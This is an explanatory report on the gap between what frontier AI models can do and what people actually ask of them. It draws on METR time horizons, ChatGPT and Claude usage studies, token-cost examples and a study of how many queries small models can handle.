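# The gap between frontier AI capability and everyday use, and what it means for adoption

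## What the gap is and the terms needed to describe it

The gap between frontier AI capability and everyday use is the difference between what the most capable AI models can do and what people and firms ask of them and get from them. A model is a program that developers make by tuning a very large set of numbers, called parameters, on huge amounts of text until the program can answer questions, write code or draft a letter. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026. An everyday request is a task that ordinary users bring to an AI system in daily life or routine work, as recorded in usage data.

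On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof by working with Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and published it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The code is 17 million lines long. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent proof checkers accepted the result.

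Alpöge spent months on repeated, expert-guided work with Claude, according to a *Quanta Magazine* report that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The same report contrasts this with OpenAI's release of 377 mathematical results in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

The frontier is easier to measure in software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, records how long they take, and runs models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time a person needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. In March 2026 the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warned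 against taking the number literally because METR had so few long tasks that the plausible range ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR added much longer tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

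People mostly ask AI for advice, information and help with writing. A typical request might be for a dinner recipe that uses up half a cabbage, or a politer version of an email to a client. The model behind ChatGPT could already answer simple questions when ChatGPT launched in 2022, according to OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026).

### Two gaps that look like one

People often treat two different problems as one when they talk about "the gap." In the first, people ask for less than the model can do. In the second, they have work they would gladly hand over, but the model fails at it or lacks the access and context it needs.

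The problem AI companies mention most is that users ask for too little. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told developers in June 2026 that today's models can do more than what people use them for, according to Microsoft's *Five ways we're confusing AI capability and AI reality*. For example, a bookkeeper might ask a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula when the model could clean and reconcile the whole file. The bookkeeper could get more out of the same model, but would have to know that the option exists, or the product would have to offer it unasked.

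But a simple request, such as one for a recipe, isn't evidence that a model's capability is being wasted. OpenAI found that 19% of paying ChatGPT Enterprise users had never tried its data analysis tool. The German technology site heise online pointed out in *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* that some of them may have no data to analyse. The gap is therefore the useful work people would have requested had they known they could, which is much harder to observe than the difference between the typical request and the hardest task a model has ever done.

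Evidence for the other gap comes from people who handed over real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that rank highest on its own capabilities index. METR found something similar in the same update that showed the week-long software tasks. Its researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites *MIT Technology Review*. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

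Part of the explanation is how developers train these systems. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. This works well where a computer can check the answer in seconds, but poorly where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. Scott gave the example of particle physics, where models can already propose experiments but get little feedback because each experiment needs expert labour and very expensive equipment.

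Context is the other part. METR stresses that its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and that its human times are based on a capable newcomer, such as a freelance contractor in the first hours of a job. An experienced employee relies on past conversations, unwritten habits and a familiar code base, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do eight hours of that employee's work. METR also found that models performed substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

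The size of the difference on real work remains unsettled. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on tasks inside their own companies. He reports that, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The exact multiples deserve little weight because they depend heavily on the extrapolation and compare different kinds of tasks. The direction of the difference agrees with what METR found about messy work.

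Confusing the two gaps leads to bad decisions. If staff give a model easier work than it can handle, training and better product design will help. If they have already tried harder work and the model did it badly, training will mostly lead to more bad work. And if a capable model doesn't have access to the relevant files, someone has to connect them, because neither training nor a stronger model will fix the problem.

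### One request, from the user to the model and back

An example shows where such connections fit. An office manager types into the company's AI assistant, "Tell the electrician Thursday works, if I'm free."

The message first goes to the harness, the software around a model that supplies its context, tools, memory, checks and retries. (METR and many engineers say "scaffold".) The model has no access to the manager's calendar and keeps no record between calls of who the manager is, so the harness assembles a longer text with the developer's standing instructions, the recent conversation, any notes it has saved about this user, the electrician's last email, and a list of tools with a description of each. One tool looks up the calendar and another drafts an email.

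The harness may also select a model for each request, which is called routing. A short scheduling message might go to a small, cheap model, and a question about a lease dispute to a frontier model. Many products send every request to the same model instead.

Next the harness sends the assembled text to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send input to another and collect the output. Firms that build their own AI products generally buy model access through an API rather than using a chat window. The model reads the text as tokens, which are often short words or fragments of longer ones, and produces its output one token at a time. Sellers usually charge for both input and output tokens. Many current models also generate reasoning tokens to work through a problem before answering, and these add to the number charged for.

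The model first outputs a short structured instruction that names the calendar tool and Thursday's date. The harness runs the lookup, adds the result (free after two o'clock) to the text and calls the model again. The model then drafts an email telling the electrician that Thursday afternoon works. The harness can check that the address matches the original sender, call the model once more if something is wrong, and show the draft to the manager, who presses send. The email is a dozen words long, but the system may have processed thousands of tokens to produce it, nearly all of them context that the manager never sees.

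If nobody had connected the calendar, even the strongest model could only guess or ask, and the manager might reasonably conclude that AI isn't good enough yet.

An agent is a model that runs the same loop over many steps, using tools with limited human input. An agent asked to get the office rewired might find three electricians, request quotes, compare them and book one, with the harness running every tool call. Orchestration means dividing work among several model calls or agents and combining the results. For example, a separate agent could deal with each electrician, and another could compare the quotes.

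The manager's company could also keep the harness and swap the model for an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Open-weight models usually have a lower price than closed models, which customers can reach only through services that the developer controls or licenses. Whether the swap is wise depends on the new model's coverage, which is the share of a set of requests that it answers well enough by a stated test. If the manager would accept 93 of 100 such drafts unedited, the model's coverage is 93%. A different set of requests or a stricter manager would give another number, so a coverage figure means little unless the requests and the test are stated.

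The harness matters even for the frontier results above. METR always tests a model in a harness that supplies tools and runs the model in a loop. Before the main run, it tries this setup on a small set of practice tasks and fixes spurious failures. A published time horizon therefore describes a model in a setup that specialists prepared with some care. An office assistant that someone configured in an afternoon may get much less out of the same model.

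### How "capability overhang" changed its meaning

This is usually called capability overhang, a term Microsoft credits to Scott. But the phrase is older and used to mean something else. In December 2022, *The Verge* applied it to skills hidden inside AI systems that researchers hadn't begun to investigate, and quoted the AI policy expert Jack Clark to that effect (article reproduced by cur.at). The following March, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, applied it to GPT-4, saying that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what the model could do or how people might misuse it (quoted in Willison, 2023). In this older sense, the term referred to experts' ignorance of what AI systems could do, and it was partly a safety worry.

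By December 2025 the emphasis had shifted to products. GeekWire reported that Scott told startup founders they were sitting on a "gigantic capability overhang" because current systems could do far more than most of the apps built on them. Scott described the obstacle as dull integration work, or "plumbing". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote of a "model overhang", meaning abilities that people can't access until they find the right prompts, adjustments or uses, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Nadella argues AI's real problem isn't capability*.

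OpenAI was moving in the same direction. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), it had complained that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, then made closing the gap the company's product goal for the coming year. Simo's *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* sets out a plan, mostly harness work, to turn ChatGPT from a chatbot into an assistant that remembers context, connects to other services and gets things done, and to give businesses a shared base for running agents.

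OpenAI defined the capability overhang in three different ways between 18 and 21 January 2026. On 18 January, it defined the overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries capture from them. On 21 January, *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defined it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. The same day, in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), George Osborne, the former British chancellor who heads the OpenAI for Countries programme, described a gap between those who take advantage of the tools and everybody else.

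These three definitions are not interchangeable, because value, usage and inequality between users can move in different directions. A firm can double its use of AI and gain nothing, and two countries can reach the same level of use while both waste most of what they pay for. OpenAI's headline statistic, that heavy users consume about seven times as much of the model's reasoning as typical ones, bears on usage and inequality but provides little direct evidence about value. The definition of 18 January is the most useful of the three because value is what a buyer cares about, though it is also the hardest to measure.

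Microsoft and OpenAI both earn more when people use more of their AI. Osborne's post promotes a programme that offers OpenAI's services to governments, and heise online described the company's warning as both advertising and analysis. The term "overhang" also slightly favours the seller, because it implies that the ability is there and customers have failed to use it. That fits the bookkeeper who asks too little, but not Epoch's staff, who asked for real work and got something below their standard. Still, a commercial motive doesn't make the observation false. Scott said bluntly that better models alone won't solve the problems of integration, trust and old computer systems, which he would have little reason to stress if his only aim were to sell the next model.

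### What remains to be settled

Whether the gap matters to a given person or firm depends on how their requests compare with what models can do. Neither a frontier achievement, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, nor a sales pitch provides this information. The gap is large but mostly harmless if an ordinary model already handles nearly all of those requests well, but it causes problems every day if the model fails on a good share of them.

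A better top model might improve every answer a little, or it might leave everyday requests such as recipes and emails unchanged and make it possible to do jobs that nobody bothered to request before. Sellers of many products have improved them beyond what mainstream customers could use, which the management scholar Clayton Christensen called overshooting. AI may or may not be another case.

Whether a firm benefits more from spending its next dollar on a stronger model or on the harness around its present one depends on what is limiting it. The office manager with the unconnected calendar would gain more from a better harness. A research group with tasks no model on the market can do, even with all the files in place, would gain more from a stronger model. Most firms don't yet know which of the two they resemble.

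## What people ask AI systems to do

The companies that run the models hold nearly all the records of what people ask them. OpenAI publishes figures on ChatGPT monthly, and Anthropic publishes a report on Claude every few months. Independent researchers have little comparable data. As Anthropic concedes, the laboratories' analyses often address their own questions, and the public collections of chats lean towards casual use. Anthropic has piloted a programme in which three outside institutions ran their own studies on Claude usage data, but most of the evidence still comes from companies reporting on their own customers.

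### How a usage study works

A usage study starts with a random sample of messages or conversations. Software strips out personal details, and a language model then labels each one, so nobody at the company has to read the chats. The company publishes the share of traffic under each label.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at OpenAI, Harvard and Duke, sorts messages with a classifier and includes the exact instructions the classifier receives. Under one instruction, the classifier judges whether the user's last message seems likely to be part of a job. A request to rewrite an HR complaint counts as work, but a question about whether ice reduces pimples doesn't. Another instruction sorts messages into asking (the user wants information or advice), doing (the user wants the model to produce something, such as a redrafted email or a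 piece of code) and expressing (neither). A third assigns one of 23 detailed labels, which the study groups into seven topics. The classifier also matches messages to O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks occupations down into standard tasks and activities.

The results depend heavily on whose messages are sampled. OpenAI's sample covers adults on plans that individuals manage themselves. It excludes company accounts, people who have opted out of having their data used for training, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that the figures therefore probably underrepresent business and technical use, where one would expect many of the hardest requests.

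What people ask AI systems to do also varies by day and season. Anthropic's earlier reports each drew on a single week. When Anthropic began sampling Claude traffic every day, it found that personal conversations rose from about 35% of the total on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A one-week sample averages out the difference between weekdays and weekends, but not the effects of tax season or school holidays.

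Labelling also introduces errors. The ChatGPT classifier is given up to ten earlier messages but no information about the user's occupation. "Make this shorter" might refer to a wedding speech or a tender document, and the earlier messages won't always show which. Chatterji and colleagues checked their instructions against human judgements of a public set of chats, which guards against gross mistakes but doesn't help with messages that people find ambiguous too. Some of the category boundaries are also debatable. OpenAI files a recipe under "seeking information", a workout plan under "practical guidance", and arithmetic under "technical help", alongside programming. A difference of two or three percentage points between topics may therefore reflect little more than how the categories were defined.

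OpenAI also adds random noise to the published shares so nobody can work backwards to a particular message. The noise hardly affects worldwide totals but makes figures for small countries and narrow groups less reliable.

O*NET describes how American employers have divided up work in the past, but much of what people ask chatbots to do doesn't belong to any one occupation. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, classified more than 800,000 work messages from US ChatGPT users in eight occupational groups, including finance, law and engineering. Of these messages, 61.5% were generic, such as writing an email or scheduling a meeting. Another 21.8% concerned the user's own occupation, and 16.8% concerned somebody else's, as when a salesperson asks for help with a customer dataset that an analyst would once have handled. A message labelled with an accountant's task may therefore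 come from someone who has never worked in accounts, and estimates of the work's value based on accountants' wages may be misleading.

### What ChatGPT's users wanted in 2025

*How People Use ChatGPT* covers the consumer version of ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. Its figures on conversation topics are based on about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to a summary from Harvard. The full analysis covered 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's announcement of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*.

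Three topics made up nearly 80% of use. Practical guidance accounted for 28.3% of messages and covers how-to advice, tutoring, creative ideas, and questions about health, fitness and looks. Users can reply to have this guidance adjusted. Writing accounted for 28.1%, and more than half of that was editing, critiquing or translating text the user had supplied. Seeking information, the closest substitute for a web search, made up 21.3%.

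Computer programming made up 4.2% of messages, less than half the share for tutoring and teaching (10.2%). The study describes this as surprising, given how much of the public discussion of AI concerns code. Programmers may have been using other tools. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, which undercuts the popular idea that people mostly want therapy and company from chatbots.

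By intent, 49% of ChatGPT messages were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. Asking was about level with doing in mid-2024 but reached 52% of messages by July 2025. Among work messages, 56% were doing, a figure that Belshaw's *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?* quotes from the paper. Most of these were requests to write or rewrite something, which made up roughly 35% of all work messages, so the typical job people gave ChatGPT was a passage of text short enough to read through before sending.

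Non-work use rose from 53% of ChatGPT messages in June 2024 to more than 70% a year later. Work messages more than tripled over the same year, so the shift isn't evidence that people tried ChatGPT at work and gave up. The shares changed because non-work messages grew faster, about eightfold. More than two-thirds of the growth in non-work use came from people who already had accounts, as they found more things in their own lives to ask about.

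### What has changed since

OpenAI has continued the series as OpenAI Signals. In the latest release, from 26 October 2026, it classifies a million messages a month up to September. The trade journalist Luis Rijo (2026) went through all 24 of the release's spreadsheets in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

| Share of consumer ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
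|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Related to work (any topic) | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Practical guidance has been the most common type of request in every month since March 2025. Looking things up now accounts for about one message in five, roughly the same as writing, according to *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026). The share of messages from users aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% in July 2024 to 30.6% in September 2026, while the share from users over 65 tripled to 2.7%.

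The drop in technical help from 13.5% to 4.6% is fairly good evidence that people no longer go to ChatGPT's chat window for it, but poor evidence that they want less of it from AI. The category covers programming, mathematics and data analysis, and the sample excludes Codex. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) acknowledges that technical work is probably moving to coding agents. When a programmer stops pasting code into ChatGPT and gives the whole job to Codex, their requests disappear from these figures just as they get harder.

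Image generation shows how quickly use can grow when a model gains an ability that ordinary people want. OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026. By August, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that images and other media, the fastest-growing topic, made up 7.8% of messages worldwide and more than a tenth in Brazil and Colombia.

The August announcement describes its findings as a shift from asking to doing, but its main evidence compares use at work with use elsewhere. People are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something at work as outside it, and that was already the pattern in 2025. Since work makes up a shrinking share of all messages, a strong preference for doing at work could easily coexist with more asking overall.

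In OpenAI's restated series, the share of ChatGPT use that is for work fell by nearly 20 points between July 2024 and September 2026, when non-work use stood at 67.8%. Chatterji and colleagues put non-work use above 70% in mid-2025, but the difference isn't evidence that work use has recovered, because OpenAI has since enlarged the monthly sample and restated the earlier months. The new series starts lower, with non-work use at 48.4% in July 2024, as Rijo (2026) points out in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*. The share of work is lowest on the free plan, where about three-quarters of messages are unrelated to a job.

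In the part of the October release that covers only work messages, OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) sorts them into 165 O*NET activities across nearly 100 countries. In the United States, making decisions and solving problems accounted for the largest share of work messages (21.6%) in the first quarter of 2026, followed by thinking creatively (15.6%) and writing up or recording information (11.8%), according to Rijo's *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (2026). Requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% of US work messages in a year, while the activity that covers most programming fell from 11.7% to 6.7%. Use is also becoming less concentrated, as the ten most common activities across 74 countries fell from 56.0% of work messages at the start of 2025 to 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026.

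The label "Making decisions and solving problems" doesn't indicate how hard the problems are. It could cover a choice between two suppliers or between two fonts. All the topic labels have this limitation, and more sampling would not remove it.

### Claude's users and the spread of simpler requests

Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by O*NET task. Claude's users have always been more technical than ChatGPT's. In November 2025, computing and mathematical tasks made up 34% of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat product, and correcting software errors alone made up 6% (Anthropic, January 2026). People used Claude.ai for more than 3,000 work tasks, but the ten most common accounted for 24% of conversations, up from 21% at the start of 2025, so use became slightly narrower as the models became more capable.

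Three months later that had reversed. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of a million Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2026. Personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. A wave of new sign-ups from about February also brought in more casual users.

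Anthropic also attributes the change to programmers moving from the chat window to Claude Code, its coding agent. The published figures don't clearly support this explanation. In the March report, computing and mathematical tasks make up 35% of Claude.ai conversations, one percentage point more than in November, but the report also describes the category as having shrunk by 18% since August. The arrival of casual users is the better-supported explanation.

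The average request also became simpler by three measures. The education needed to understand a typical prompt fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years. The time a person would need to do the task without AI fell by about two minutes. Anthropic also estimates the value of tasks from the average hourly wage of the US workers who normally do them, and this fell from $49.3 to $47.9. These changes are small, and much of the decline came from more questions about things like sports results and the weather. The tasks with the newest users included writing haikus and choosing food for a party, while those with the most experienced users included AI research and revising manuscripts.

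The simplest account is that early adopters bring specialised work and later users bring everyday questions. The ChatGPT study complicates this a little, because existing users shifted towards personal use over time. On Claude, by contrast, people who had been users for a year had a smaller share of personal conversations than newcomers (38% against 44%). The two findings are compatible, since the first follows the same people over time and the second compares different people at a single point in time. People who joined Claude early and stayed probably did both for professional reasons. Anthropic has also found that experienced users get better results, though this matters more for adoption than for the mix of requests.

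In June 2026 Anthropic added a breakdown of conversations by what the user takes away from them. The figures cover ordinary chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. Explanations were the most common, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Code and other technical outputs together made up about a sixth.

| Purpose of the conversation | Commonest outputs |
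|---|---|
| Work | Documents and reports 20%, explanations 9%, email drafts 7% |
| Coursework | Documents and reports 21%, explanations 20%, educational materials 11% |
| Personal | Explanations 25%, recommendations 22%, documents 6% |

This is easier to interpret than an O*NET task, because "document" means the same thing in any job. It also makes Claude's users look more like ChatGPT's than the task figures do. Both groups mostly want explanations or recommendations outside work and text at work.

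### Chat, coding agents and the API

The mix of requests in Claude Code and the API looks quite different from the mix in chat. Nearly half of API traffic in November 2025 was computing and mathematical work. While chat use became more varied, the ten most common API tasks grew from 28% of API traffic in August 2025 to 33% in February 2026. This concentration is to be expected, because a firm that writes a program to sort invoices will send thousands of nearly identical requests.

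Besides coding requests, programs send AI models thousands of everyday office requests through the API, with no person typing them. Office and administrative tasks, such as processing documents and managing email, reached 13% of API traffic in November. Automated sales outreach and financial market monitoring both at least doubled their share between November and February. In sales outreach, the model researches potential customers and drafts emails to them.

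People behave differently in an agent as well, even when they want the same thing. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. (Users leave more decisions to the model in Claude Code across most kinds of output.)

This makes usage figures hard to compare. OpenAI counts messages, so it would record the first blog post as 13 requests and the second as one. Anthropic's chat figures count conversations, so each post would appear once. Claude Code breaks its work into many small calls, and the classifier for Anthropic's API data labels each call as a separate task, so the same article might appear there as several dozen tasks.

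### Three ways of counting the same use

The choice of unit matters even more when requests differ in size. Suppose a firm's staff have 1,000 conversations with AI in a month. Of these, 900 are quick questions that use 2,000 tokens each, and 90 are requests for reports that use 20,000 tokens each. The other 10 are agent sessions, in which a model works through a large codebase and fixes bugs, using two million tokens each time.

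The firm sends the questions to a small model that costs $0.50 per million tokens, the reports to a frontier model at $10, and the agent sessions to an open-weight model at $1. Providers actually charge different rates for input and output, but this example uses a single price per model to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Conversations | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick questions | 900 (90%) | 1.8 million (8%) | $0.90 (2%) |
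| Reports | 90 (9%) | 1.8 million (8%) | $18.00 (46%) |
| Agent sessions | 10 (1%) | 20 million (85%) | $20.00 (51%) |

Most of this firm's AI conversations are questions, but software agents use nearly all of its tokens. The reports cost almost as much as the agents, even though they use less than a tenth as many tokens. If the engineers moved their agents to the frontier model, the agent bill would rise from $20 to $200, or 91% of the new total, with no change in what people asked for.

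The figures are made up, but token use does vary widely between tasks. Among work conversations in chat and Cowork, Anthropic found that a typical explanation used about a fifth as many tokens as the median conversation, while building an app used more than three times the median. An app therefore takes at least about 15 times as many tokens as an explanation, and this excludes Claude Code, where the longest coding sessions happen. Explanations are the most common output of Claude's chats, but they must account for a much smaller share of the computing than of the chats.

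Token use rises with the value of the work on average, but it isn't a measure of that value. Conversations about the tasks of the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those about the tasks of the worst-paid third. There are large exceptions, however. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens. A pharmacist's question about whether two drugs interact can be short and still be very important.

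Dollar figures need the most care because they can measure two different things. In the example, they are what a buyer pays for the model. Anthropic's task values instead estimate the hourly wage for equivalent human labour. A quick question that costs a tenth of a cent to answer might correspond to work paid at $48 an hour, and neither figure measures what the answer was worth to the person who asked.

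The right measure of AI use depends on the question. Counts of people or conversations show what the public uses AI for, while token counts are better for planning a data centre and dollar figures for studying the market for models. Using one measure to answer another's question can mislead. For example, most of a company's conversations in a given month may be simple even if most of its tokens go to complex work. Almost all the published evidence that everyday requests are modest is based on counts of messages and conversations, and most of it comes from products that leave out the heaviest users.

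### Do experts bring harder tasks?

If most requests are simple because most people have simple needs, specialists should make more complex requests. Scientists are a good test of this because they have hard problems and plenty of reason to want help.

Anthropic released a study of researchers on 5 November 2026. It covers 207,049 sessions on consumer plans from August and September and a survey of 528 scientists, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. The study compares how often each research activity appears in Claude sessions with the estimated share of time researchers spend on it.

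| Activity | Share of researchers' time | Share of chat and Cowork sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Researchers bring more technical work to AI systems than the public does. Data analysis alone makes up a third of their chat sessions, whereas programming, mathematics and data analysis together account for under 5% of ChatGPT messages. The surveyed scientists ranked coming up with ideas and hypotheses as most important to research results and data gathering second, but both appear much less often in Claude sessions than in a researcher's working week. Ideas are especially rare in Claude Code, where their share is less than a third of their share of researchers' time.

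Researchers tend to bring Claude work it does well. Tasks in the top fifth of Anthropic's capability ratings appeared in chat and Cowork about twice as often as the time researchers spend on them would predict, and in Claude Code four times as often as predicted. This looks like sensible delegation, with scientists handing over the work they can trust a model to do. It also means that demand for abilities models lack would be slow to appear in usage records, since people don't keep asking for things they expect to go badly.

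There are several possible reasons why requests for hypotheses are missing. Some scientists like to develop their own ideas, and some think current models aren't good at it. An idea may also come up during a session that the classifier has labelled as data analysis. The lack of data-gathering requests is easier to explain, since much of that work is physical. A better model should bring more requests for hypotheses if current models are too weak, but it may not if scientists want to keep the interesting part for themselves.

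Most of the people surveyed were active AI users in the life and health sciences, so their ranking may not hold for physicists or historians. "Data analysis" is also another label that doesn't specify difficulty, since it covers both a first-year student's bar chart and a month-long reanalysis of a clinical trial. The study can show that experts bring different kinds of work, but it provides much less evidence about whether that work is near the limit of what models can do.

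The use of coding agents is another sign of what people ask AI systems to do, because people tend to give them whole jobs instead of single questions. In February and March 2026, Anthropic surveyed quantitative social scientists, who write code and analyse data for a living. Economists were the heaviest users of coding agents, at 39%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents*. Anthropic recruited respondents by offering access to its premium accounts, so the share among all economists may be lower. Most economists hadn't yet adopted a coding agent, even though they had the skills to use one and obvious work to give it.

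What researchers ask for may depend as much on the product as on their expertise. Anthropic also looked at a separate sample of sessions in Claude Science, a version of Claude for researchers that entered beta testing on 30 June. Ideas and hypotheses made up 8% of those sessions, about twice their share in ordinary chat and slightly above their share of researchers' time. The scientists who sought out a new research tool may have been unusually willing to discuss ideas with a model, or the tool may have made such discussion easier.

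## How everyday requests compare with what models can do

Usage records show what people ask for, but not how hard the requests are. Giving the same requests to models of very different strength tests difficulty more directly. A request is well within frontier capability if a model that runs on a desktop computer answers it as well as one that needs a data centre, and beyond it if even the strongest models usually fail.

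### A million queries for small models

In *Intelligence per Watt*, first posted in November 2025, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues made this comparison on a large scale. The researchers, from Stanford University and the AI cloud company Together AI, wanted to know how much of data centres' current work could move to people's own machines.

They tested more than 20 small models, meaning models with at most 20 billion active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. Some of these models store far more parameters than they use at once. The strongest, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, stores 120 billion but still counts as small. It needs a computer with a lot of memory, such as a 128 GB Mac Studio, so most people couldn't run it on the laptop they already own.

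Each query is a single message that gets a single answer, with no tools or follow-up questions. The queries come from four collections, and the test for success differs between them.

| Collection | Queries | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat: real ChatGPT prompts | 500,000 | The answer beats or ties with a larger model's answer |
| NaturalReasoning: questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and other fields | 500,000 | The answer agrees with a reference answer |
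| SuperGPQA: graduate-level multiple choice | 26,500 | The right option |
| MMLU Pro: multiple choice on general knowledge | 12,000 | The right option |

Most chat requests have no single correct answer, so the researchers compared each small model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, then the top-ranked open model on a public leaderboard. A language model judged the replies. The researchers instructed it to write its own answer first and then decide whether the request was open-ended or technical. It judged replies to open-ended requests on correctness, helpfulness, relevance, conciseness and creativity, and replies to technical ones only on correctness. It could rate either reply as slightly or much better, or declare a tie.

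The researchers then calculated coverage for the best small model of each year.

| Year | Best small model | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B | 23.2% |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7% |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | 71.3% |

The share of queries that small models can handle tripled in two years. The study's headline figure, 88.7%, is the share they could handle if someone picked the best small model for each query.

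"Intelligence per watt" is the share of queries a model answers well, divided by the power it draws. It rose 5.3-fold over the same period, 3.1-fold from better models and 1.7-fold from better chips. Data-centre chips still did at least 1.4 times better than a Mac running the same model, so the savings the researchers expect come from using smaller models, not from home computers being more efficient.

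### Chat and technical reasoning

The average combines very different figures for chat and everything else. The researchers also ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, three closed frontier models of the time, on the same queries.

| | GPT-OSS-120B | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat (WildChat) | 88.9% | 89.5% |
| Open reasoning questions (NaturalReasoning) | 64.9% | 82.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU Pro) | 80.4% | 87.4% |
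| Graduate-level questions (SuperGPQA) | 51.5% | 66.5% |

On chat, the small model and the best closed model were level. On the other three collections the closed model led by 7 to 18 points. (Some of GPT-OSS-120B's scores differ by up to four points between tables in the study, which doesn't affect the pattern.)

Small models were weakest in technical fields. Choosing the best small model for each query gave coverage above 93% in creative fields but only about 60% in architecture and engineering. At least one small model succeeded on 98.9% of the architecture and engineering questions people brought to a chatbot, compared with 40.8% of NaturalReasoning questions from the same field. Asking what a load-bearing wall does and calculating how far a beam will sag both fall under engineering, but only the calculation is likely to be difficult for a small model.

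Some of that difference comes from the grading, because a chat answer only had to be as good as another model's, while a reasoning answer had to be correct.

Among chat queries, small models did worst on office and administrative work, at 91.6%. That is still high, but this category is the closest to what many firms would want to automate.

The researchers also sorted queries by the size of model needed to solve them. Small models' success rate on chat queries rose from 29% in 2023 to 98% in 2025, with large gains at every level of difficulty. On the hardest group of reasoning questions, their success rate rose from 3.3% to 4.7%. That score is low partly because the group consists of questions that current models had failed, but the next-hardest group also improved slowly, from 8% to 32%.

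### Reasons to discount the 88.7%

GPT-OSS-120B's 71.3% matches a plain average of its scores on the four collections, and the headline 88.7% is close to such an average, so the headline figure isn't the share of a million queries that small models answered well. A plain average gives 12,000 multiple-choice questions as much weight as 500,000 chats. If every query counted equally, GPT-OSS-120B would score about 76%.

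A bigger problem is that the researchers assumed perfect selection, counting a query as covered if any of the small models had succeeded on it. Nobody can know in advance which model will succeed, and this method also counts lucky guesses. MMLU Pro questions have ten options, so if 20 models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 88% of the questions (1 − 0.9²⁰). Real models do much better than guessing and have different strengths, but some of the 17-point gain over the best single model must come from having so many tries. Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge this effect when they explain why their small models together beat a group of only three frontier models on reasoning.

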